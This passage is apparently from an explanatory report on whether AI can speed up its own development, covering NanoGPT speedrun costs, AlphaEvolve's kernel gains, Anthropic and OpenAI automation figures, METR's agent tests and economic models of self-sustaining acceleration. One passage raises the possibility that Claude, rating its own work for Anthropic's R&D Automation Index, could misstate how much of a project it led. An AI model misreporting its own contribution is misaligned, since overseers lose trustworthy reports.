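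The early gains came mostly from existing techniques. METR classified the first 77 records with an AI model's help and split the 31-fold speedup according to where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. FlexAttention alone cut the time by 30%. Its developers had already done the difficult work, so the contestant mainly had to switch to it.

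This borrowing is much of the reason entry became so cheap. Karpathy's llm.c, the code behind the 45-minute record, is about 4,000 lines long. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a post that explains how to train the smallest GPT-2 with it. The training text is free to download. A newcomer can rent eight H100s for three hours instead of buying them. They can also check the result against GPT-2 itself, because OpenAI published the model's parameters (its weights). Someone who only wants to *use* GPT-2 can download those weights instead of training a model.

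### What the next record costs

The time fell 15-fold in the contest's first eight months and by about half in the next 14. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a stall near three minutes that lasted until July 2025, after which contestants cut the time to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

METR (2026) estimated how much human work the records had taken. It asked two of the most active contestants about six of their records, had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled those estimates up to match the interviews. The total came to about 1,650 hours by April 2026, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. The first 19 records, which cut the time from 45 minutes to about three, accounted for roughly $50,000. The remaining $200,000 went into cutting the time by a further 57%. Each 1% gain therefore cost about $200 at first and about $2,500 later, once contestants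 had to find ideas of their own.

Over the same two years, the cost of training the small model fell more than 30-fold, while the cost of the next improvement rose about 12-fold. The labour also cost almost six times as much as OpenAI's original training run, though the $43,000 for that run excludes OpenAI's research, just as Karpathy's $73 excludes the work of everyone who found the methods.

After January 2025, however, METR finds that the labour needed for a 1% gain stayed roughly constant while the speed doubled. Taken literally, this implies a total elasticity of about 1, the threshold between slowing growth and self-sustaining acceleration. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The AI model's estimates agree poorly with what contestants reported for individual records, and METR's total leaves out work on the papers that inspired some of those records. It also leaves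 out one contestant's background thinking and discussion, which he put at about 500 hours over a year, nearly a third of METR's total for everybody.

One of the two contestants told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and they tested most ideas on a single processor.

### The frontier moves the other way

GPT-2 was among the most capable language models of 2019, and training it cost $43,000. According to Tom's Hardware, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released four years later, cost $100 million. That is an increase of about 2,300-fold, or sevenfold a year, though two models are weak evidence of a trend and $100 million is a round number. The growth in training compute implies a slower increase. Epoch AI's figure for frontier language models is fivefold growth a year, and in Gundlach's comparison of the H100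 with the TPU v3, a dollar buys 1.6 times as much computing each year. At those rates, the cost of a frontier run still triples annually.

Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 in January 2026 took 24 processor hours. Meta used 30.8 million processor hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, enough to train GPT-2 more than a million times. At the $3 per processor hour that Karpathy paid, Llama's final run would cost about $92 million. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the processors in Llama's run could have used about 22 million kilowatt-hours, compared with 17 for Karpathy's. DeepSeek-V3's much shorter run took as many processor hours as about 115,000 reproductions of GPT-2. None of these figures includes salaries, failed runs or experiments.

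The cost of repeating a past result has therefore fallen by a factor of hundreds, while the cost of training the next leading model has risen by a factor of thousands. In 2019, $43,000 would have covered all of GPT-2's training, but four years later it would have covered only 0.04% of GPT-4's. If the cost of a GPT-4-level model also fell 2.5-fold a year, it would take about eight and a half years to reach $43,000, and leading models would have advanced further by then. It could take less time, because some methods save more at larger scales.

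Prices for using models show the same split. In November 2025, Gundlach and co-authors reported that the price of a given level of capability keeps falling, while the cost of running frontier systems on benchmarks rises. Users who always want the best system may therefore pay more each year.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make some frontier capabilities widely available quickly. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they trail the best closed models by about four months. But developers still needed millions of processor hours to train open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. A short lag therefore helps people who use or adapt a model much more than people who want to train a competitor from scratch.

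### Whether small experiments help large models

The contest would also make the next advance easier if cheap experiments on small models improved the largest ones. Muon is the best evidence that they can. METR notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two very large Chinese models, adopted it. Several of Muon's details came from an earlier speedrun on image recognition, so small contests can also build on each other.

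Keller Jordan, who founded the NanoGPT speedrun, tested the methods of October 2024 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times as large as the contest's. The larger model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's earlier method, a 2.5-fold saving. The same methods had made the small model train about 3.5 times as fast. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gain carried over to the larger model. Gundlach also finds similar gains for models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger ones for the small model.

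A frontier model is much larger still, and METR notes that different methods may matter for models with more than 100 billion parameters. Jordan concedes that some of the contest's techniques probably won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. Other gains depend on the contest's rules. One compiler setting cut the measured time by about three seconds but added about 25 minutes of preparation, which didn't count towards the result. The organisers later banned it.

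The more serious limit is that Gundlach finds no method in the speedrun whose advantage clearly grows with scale, though such methods account for most of the historical gain. A contestant with eight processors and a two-minute target has no reason to keep a method that helps only in a run a million times larger. METR adds that developers may not learn how well a pre-training method works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. Small teams can therefore supply some of the ideas, but only a company with a frontier budget can find out which ones work on frontier models.

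## AI systems used to improve AI systems

Developers already train new models partly on the output of older ones. They also give AI systems a growing share of the research, such as writing training code and running experiments. This is the most direct form of the feedback loop, because a better model can help find the methods used to build its successor.

AlphaEvolve, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, was one of the first systems with published results. It improves a program by rewriting parts of it and testing the result (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

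### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and gives it one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It takes a program from its database, along with a few other earlier programs for inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
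3. The language model proposes changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve applies them.
4. The evaluator scores the new program. It can begin with small, easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the program with its score and favours the better programs when it picks starting points for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a faster one that supplied many ideas and a more capable one that supplied fewer but better ones. Because the evaluator runs every program, a wrong idea gets a bad score and does little harm. But the method works only for problems that a computer can grade, and testing a single program may take around 100 hours of processor time.

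Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see which ones mattered. In a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, it did worse when it used only a small language model or when it had to start from the original program every time. Better language models therefore make AlphaEvolve better, and it would contribute to its own improvement if its discoveries helped Google train better models.

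### A 23% gain that becomes 1%

Google used its AI system AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by dividing them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and details of the chip, so engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule using half of the matrix shapes Google collected from real use, and Google tested the result on the other half. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average, and Novikov and colleagues report that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

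A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 81% of the original time (1 ÷ 1.23), which saves 19%. If that reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total (1% ÷ 19%). Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%. This limit is called Amdahl's law, and Brooks applied the same arithmetic to programmers' tools.

A 1% saving is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars when training costs tens of millions, but it is small compared with the usual rate of progress. If training efficiency triples every year, as the lower estimates for language models suggest, developers gain 1% about every three days. AlphaEvolve would have to make around 110 improvements of this size a year to account for all of that gain.

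The gain for Google's data centres was similar in size. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for matching jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Capacity is lost when a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, because it can't accept another job. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the formula had been in use for over a year. The formula gives Google a small, permanent increase in capacity but doesn't make capacity grow faster.

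The saving in engineers' time may matter more. The announcement says AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks to days, while Novikov and colleagues say the work previously took several months. Either saving is large, but it strengthens the loop only if the engineers use the time to find further improvements.

AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit for Google's TPU chip, but Novikov and colleagues mention that conventional synthesis software had independently found the same improvement, so AlphaEvolve probably added less than it seemed to. They call the gains in AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models "moderate" and say that each cycle of improvement takes months.

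A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system in TPU design. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This gain is larger than Gemini's 1%, probably because Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's training much more thoroughly. Google DeepMind did not update the 1% figure.

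### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have published broader measurements of how much AI contributes to their research. Outsiders can't fully check the results because the companies measured themselves, and both companies sell the models they measured.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) covers code and experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic added its R&D Automation Index, and OpenAI published *Research acceleration*.

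| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Merged lines of code per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Speedup of a small training program | about 3-fold, May 2025 | about 52-fold, April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
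| OpenAI | AI agents' working time for each human workday | under 1 workday, before June 2026 | 3.1 workdays, mid-August 2026 |

Anthropic can attribute 80% of the lines in its production code to Claude. Its managers have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research argues that nobody knows how to convert such a share into a gain in engineers' speed. AI could write most of the code while total output rises only slightly, for example if it mostly writes one-off scripts that people would have done without. Redwood Research still considers the share of merged code worth tracking.

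Anthropic says that eightfold growth in lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR also warns that such surveys are hard to calibrate. But METR criticises the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

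Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The task can be used to compare models with each other and with people, but Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a gain in real training. The result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. AlphaEvolve started from code that experts had already tuned, and it cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

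The R&D Automation Index measures more directly who does the research, since it counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model that inaccurately rates how much of a project it led would bias the index, even if the trend is real.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research on people's instructions, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results, and they have to help with much of the work in between. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

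The figure of 3.1 workdays measures how long agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For example, three agents that each spend a day on the same failed idea add three days to the total.

Agents are also an input to research. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. At $600 a day, the total is $150,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than its public price. Any calculation of research productivity has to count this computing as research effort.

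### From more use to faster progress

Most of these figures measure how much AI is used, such as the share of code that Claude writes, or the speed of a task, such as the 52-fold gain. They don't measure the pace of progress, meaning how fast new models become more capable or cheaper to train.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 30 writing code, 40 waiting for experiments and 30 choosing ideas and checking results. AI then takes over all of the coding and does it ten times as fast:

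| What one measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 100% |
| Speed of coding | 10 times as fast |
| Length of the project | 73 days instead of 100 |
| Speed of the project | 1.37 times as fast |
| Pace of progress, if half of it comes from more training compute | 1.18 times as fast |

The figures are invented, but the gain shrinks in a similar way wherever AI speeds up only part of the work. The last row also assumes that new ideas are no harder to find than before. Demirer and colleagues found the same kind of loss among software developers outside the laboratories, whose code output grew much more than their number of releases.

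The example may also understate AI's contribution. Researchers who get more done per day can run several projects at once, and agents can help them with planning and analysis. OpenAI reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any other month since its records began in January 2025. But its supply of computing also grew substantially over that period, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

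### Research without an automatic score

AI systems have done best where a computer can score the result. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, teams of Claude agents investigated whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

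The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A method can therefore score well on a small version of a problem without solving the real one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on a more open-ended task. They gave the agents the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results show that agents can carry out a whole project without producing research that experts accept.

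Part of the missing skill is judgement about what to do next. Anthropic identified moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive detour while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion as better in 51% of 129 cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

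Those cases favour the models, because Anthropic selected them because the researcher had chosen poorly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If good and bad human choices were equally common, a model with these two scores would beat the researcher in about 42% of cases. It would then be useful as a second opinion, but worse than the researcher if it made every decision.

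### How far an agent's budget goes

The NanoGPT speedrun compares people and agents more fairly than unoptimised code does. The contest is scored automatically, and people have already found most of the easy improvements. In July 2026, METR used it to measure what it calls an agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

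METR compared AI agents with human labour, which it estimated at about $2,500 for each 1% gain. It had the agents try to improve on a March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and gave them continuous access to four machines with H100 processors. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran the models' final programs. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that keeps its fastest result will sometimes keep one that was fast by chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. Even for the best models, only about 70% of the changes would have met the contest organisers' standards.

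At METR's price for human labour, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a gain of about 1.2%. People had cut NanoGPT's training time about 31-fold in the previous two years. METR concludes that agents working alone did not dramatically change the pace of progress on NanoGPT.

METR's test has several weaknesses. Running experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts, and METR thinks a better set-up would be much cheaper. It doubts that this would let the agents achieve a larger maximum gain, because their progress levelled off. The price of human labour is also uncertain, and nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows whether those companies had trained their models on the contest. Most importantly, METR tested agents working alone, whereas people in the laboratories mostly work with them. A researcher and an agent together might do better than either alone.

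The expenditure horizon also overstates what an agent saves. Suppose an agent gains 0.8% for $500 but needs another $2,500 to reach 1.2%. People would also need $3,000 to reach 1.2%, so at that point the agent has saved nothing. If researchers stop the agent at $500, they save $1,500, because the same 0.8% gain would have cost $2,000 in human labour. METR recommends handing the work back to people once the next dollar spent on them would produce a larger gain than the next dollar spent on the agent.

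### Picking the low apples

Even if an agent can beat a person for $500, running it twice would not double the gain. METR explains this using the apple-picking model, which Cunningham and Shetty proposed in 2026. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree, and an agent can reach only some of them. It picks those quickly and cheaply, and then more money buys very little. People work more slowly but can reach further.

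Take a training program with many possible improvements of 1% each. People can find any of them for $2,500. An agent can find five of them for $100 each and none of the others:

| Spending | Gain from people alone | Gain from the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 5% |
| $2,500 | 1% | 5% |
| $12,500 | 5% | 5% |
| $25,000 | 10% | 5% |

For simplicity, the table adds the percentages. The expenditure horizon is $12,500, although the agent stopped making progress after $500 of spending. A second run of the same agent would find nothing new.

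Under the model, earlier work by agents makes a later agent look worse, but earlier work by people doesn't change how agents compare with people. If this is right, the contest's long history of human work does not spoil METR's test, but recent records set with AI help might. In an earlier note from April 2026, METR lists other reports of agents improving training code, including Karpathy's nanochat. People rarely publish failed attempts, so it is hard to tell how common such successes are.

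AI can keep contributing to AI progress if each new model finds improvements that the previous one couldn't, but the contributions come in batches. This feedback loop sustains the acceleration only if each batch helps enough in building a model that can find the next one. METR's comparison of older and newer models fits the idea that new models find new improvements, since GPT-5.5 found real gains where GPT-5 found only noise. The comparison can't show whether those gains would help build a better successor.

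Agents may also become able to keep finding improvements for as long as people do. Their returns would then no longer fall faster than human returns, and the two curves might never cross. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

### Has the pace of progress changed?

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that AI models were improving at an accelerating rate. Its main evidence was the length of the tasks they could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length had been doubling about every seven months, but by then it was doubling about every four.

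More training compute and more researchers could produce the same trend, so one would have to estimate and subtract their effects to isolate AI's contribution. METR adds that such evidence always comes late, because a research gain shows up only once a laboratory has trained a model with it.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. By then, the share of research that Claude led had risen from under 1% to 26% in six months. The finding is consistent with a smaller effect, such as a pace 50% faster than without AI, which would still matter a great deal over several years. But it rules out treating the eightfold growth in code, or the fourfold gain that staff reported, as a measure of how much faster the company's models improve.

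Ramez Naam, who had earlier argued that minds get harder to design as they become more intelligent, reached a sceptical conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* the same month. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, while OpenAI reports that agents' success rates on tasks from its own researchers generally rose between January and July. Both can be true, because success rates can rise as researchers learn which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them, even if the model is no better at research. OpenAI also had an AI system judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an unclear outcome.

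Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, so it now has Claude check every proposed change as well. In a test on past incidents with its chatbot's website, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. Another apparent limit on the pace of work is that, by the company's account, staff produce more ideas and prototypes than it can pursue.

Computing power is the other likely limit. In August 2026 OpenAI moved work on its new model Astra to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the processors allocated to training experiments with models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly reassigned processors to experiments with other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI sees this as evidence that computing power stays valuable when new rules restrict one use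 of it. The quick reassignment also suggests that researchers had more experiments waiting than processors to run them on. If so, agents that write experiments faster would mostly lengthen the queue.

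## Estimates of whether the feedback is strong enough

To judge whether AI research could speed itself up, economists have tried to reduce the feedback to a single number, the return to research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimate it for several kinds of software. They use Charles Jones's model of innovation in this form:

growth rate = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology and I is research effort. β measures how quickly percentage gains get harder as the technology improves, λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and θ is a constant. For growth to stay steady, extra effort has to make up exactly for the extra difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of the technology. This gives:

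return to research = λ ÷ β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

The same formula shows why progress keeps accelerating on its own if the return is above 1 and AI does all the research. On a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β.

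### Returns in different fields

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses these estimates to forecast what would happen if AI took over all AI research. The table shows the estimates next to the result of dividing the two growth rates. Ranges are 90% intervals, and ± marks one standard error.

| Field | Return to research | Uncertainty | Growth rates divided | Value used by Forethought |
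|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program Stockfish | 0.83 | ±0.15 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.45 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | – | – | 4 | about 4 |
| US total factor productivity | 0.25 | ±0.06 | 0.27 | – |

Most of the software estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. That estimate also has the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues assumed that SAT solvers double in efficiency every two years, because Fichte and colleagues had found that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. *GATE* (2025), which models the economic effects of AI automation, uses a return of 1.25 for software in general.

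Stockfish has the best data, with 255 measurements of progress. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate of 0.83. Dividing the rates treats all progress as the result of growth in effort, although a program also improves when effort stays constant. If effort did not grow at all, the result would be infinite. At the careful estimate, a fully automated Stockfish project would slow down slightly, with each fourfold improvement reducing its growth rate by about 11%.

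The estimate also depends on the period chosen. The figure for linear programming uses the ninefold gain of the last two decades. Bixby measured a 3,300-fold gain between 1988 and 2004. If the number of researchers had grown as fast in that period as in the last two decades, dividing the growth rates would have given about 7.

### What the counts of research effort leave out

For the four fields listed in the table between Stockfish and algorithms in general, Erdil and colleagues counted the people who had published papers on each subject. This count can be too narrow or too broad. For example, the number of people working on the best chess programs can grow much faster than the number working on game-playing programs of any kind, because it starts lower. Counting only the first group would then give a lower return.

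Even a long record may not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. US productivity and research effort rose together so steadily that 66 yearly observations are only about as informative as three for this purpose. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on US productivity.

Researchers also duplicate each other's work. In the Stockfish data, λ is 0.39, so doubling the number of tests raises the rate of progress by only 31%, and duplication may be part of the reason. The return to research already accounts for duplication among human researchers. But if thousands of copies of one AI model repeated each other's ideas more often than people do, their return would be lower.

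The estimates for fields other than Stockfish also leave out experimental compute. Image recognition doubled in efficiency every nine months, which is about 92% growth a year, compounded continuously. Dividing this by the growth in the number of researchers, about 64% a year, gives the return of 1.45 in the table. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. If experimental compute had grown at that rate and taken half of the research budget, research effort would also have grown by about 92% a year, and the return would be 1.0, which is the threshold.

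### If AI took over software research

Forethought explains the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AI researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AI researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, this example implies that efficiency would reach infinity after eight months.

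The same reasoning works for any return. In the following examples, the first doubling takes 30 days:

| Return to research | Work for each doubling, relative to the one before | Length of the first four doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 30, 41, 55, 74 |
| 1 | 2 times | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 30, 19, 12, 8 |

Even at a return of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought estimates that efficiency took about six months to double in 2025. It starts with a shorter doubling time because it expects the computing power that trained an AI system to run copies equivalent to millions of researchers. So full automation could greatly speed up progress without causing self-sustaining acceleration afterwards.

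Forethought raises the measured returns by up to a factor of 2 to account for improvements that developers make after the main training run, and by up to another factor of 2 for new capabilities that measures of efficiency miss, which gives a return of 1 to 4. It then lowers this to 0.5–2 because past researchers had growing computing power, whereas its scenario holds hardware fixed. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range includes values above and below the threshold. Forethought considers acceleration reasonably likely but is not confident.

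### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The main objection is that AI researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, any researcher could run experiments at that scale. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

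Training a model as capable as GPT-3 with less compute doesn't help much if researchers need to test ideas on models close to the size of the latest one. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms improve experiments and frontier training runs equally, so a laboratory that uses the gain to train a more capable model can't run more near-frontier experiments than before. Evidence that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale makes this problem more serious. Forethought concedes that past researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale, which they couldn't have done with fixed hardware.

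Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, and a return above 1 is enough for acceleration. If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes the bottleneck. At an elasticity of 0.5, with both inputs equally important at the start, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would only double effective research effort. Progress could then accelerate only if improvements made further improvements so much easier that it could have accelerated even with a fixed human team, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

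They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much computing per employee the companies used as computing became cheaper relative to wages, and calculated the elasticity in two ways:

| What researchers need | Elasticity of substitution | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments of nearly frontier size | −0.10 | 0.18 |

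An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

The results differ because frontier models grew. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which looks as if computing can easily replace staff. But an experiment of nearly frontier size became more expensive relative to staff, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as one would expect if their researchers couldn't do without such experiments.

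Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. The estimate for computing power has better data, but taking account of the size of frontier models should not have changed the result if that estimate described research correctly. The estimate for experiments has a serious data problem. *The Information* had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would affect the elasticity only if the true ratio changed.

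The higher figure is also uncertain because it depends on how the price of computing is calculated. Another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 but too close to tell which side of 1 the true value is on. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both. A more reliable but expensive test would give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a newer model of automated AI research but leaves out these bottlenecks.

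### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues examine the feedback from today's AI, which still works alongside people. In September 2026 they rearranged their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into a product of three terms, which must exceed 1:

1. The return to research. They set this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year.
2. The elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capabilities, for which they found almost no direct evidence.
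3. The elasticity of capabilities with respect to algorithmic efficiency. They estimate it at 6.5, using the relationship between training compute and Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score.

With this index, a value of 6.5 means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Research effort must therefore grow by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for each extra point. At this threshold, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 1%. With a return of 1, that eventually produces another 1% gain.

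To see how close AI has come to the threshold, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. If research effort also rose fourfold, it increased by about 9% per point (log 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087). Research effort would have had to rise almost 12-fold to reach the threshold.

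### How much the result depends on its inputs

The calculation is easy to repeat with other published figures. METR's survey of technical workers found gains in value of 1.4 to 2 times, and Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, tenfold growth raises the return to research from 1 to about 2.1. The table gives the product of the three terms:

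| Rise in research effort over 16 points | If efficiency grows threefold a year | If efficiency grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only one combination exceeds 1, and it relies on the fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and it measured how much AI helped people, who are only one input to research. If staff make up half of research effort and become four times as productive while experimental compute stays the same, total effort only doubles.

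The return to research is also uncertain because research effort is hard to measure. Companies publish their total headcount more often than their number of researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower return unless efficiency also grew faster.

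The value of 6.5 depends on the assumption that a given percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities exactly as much as the same percentage increase in training compute. This assumption is false for efficiency gains that depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more training compute than a company has. In that case, automated researchers could find excellent algorithms that nobody had enough compute to use.

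Another way to estimate the missing term starts with inference compute, the computing used to run finished models, including AI researchers. Older estimates imply that one extra index point is worth about as much as a 15–30% increase in inference compute. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that goes to inference gives the effect on total research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, companies would need to spend between about half and all of their research budgets on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is still low, which supports their conclusion that the feedback doesn't yet sustain itself.

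Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback to get stronger, however. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the value of an extra point has probably risen. Reported productivity gains have increased, and OpenAI's growing use of computing for coding suggests that the company gets more from AI researchers than before. The effect of the most recent points could be much larger than the average over all 16. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

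Faster progress alone would not confirm that the feedback is strong enough, because total effort may also be growing faster. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that AI can reduce the human effort needed for an improvement while increasing the computation. Sunehag reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems whose successors need less work to make the next comparable improvement.

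### Thorstad's objection

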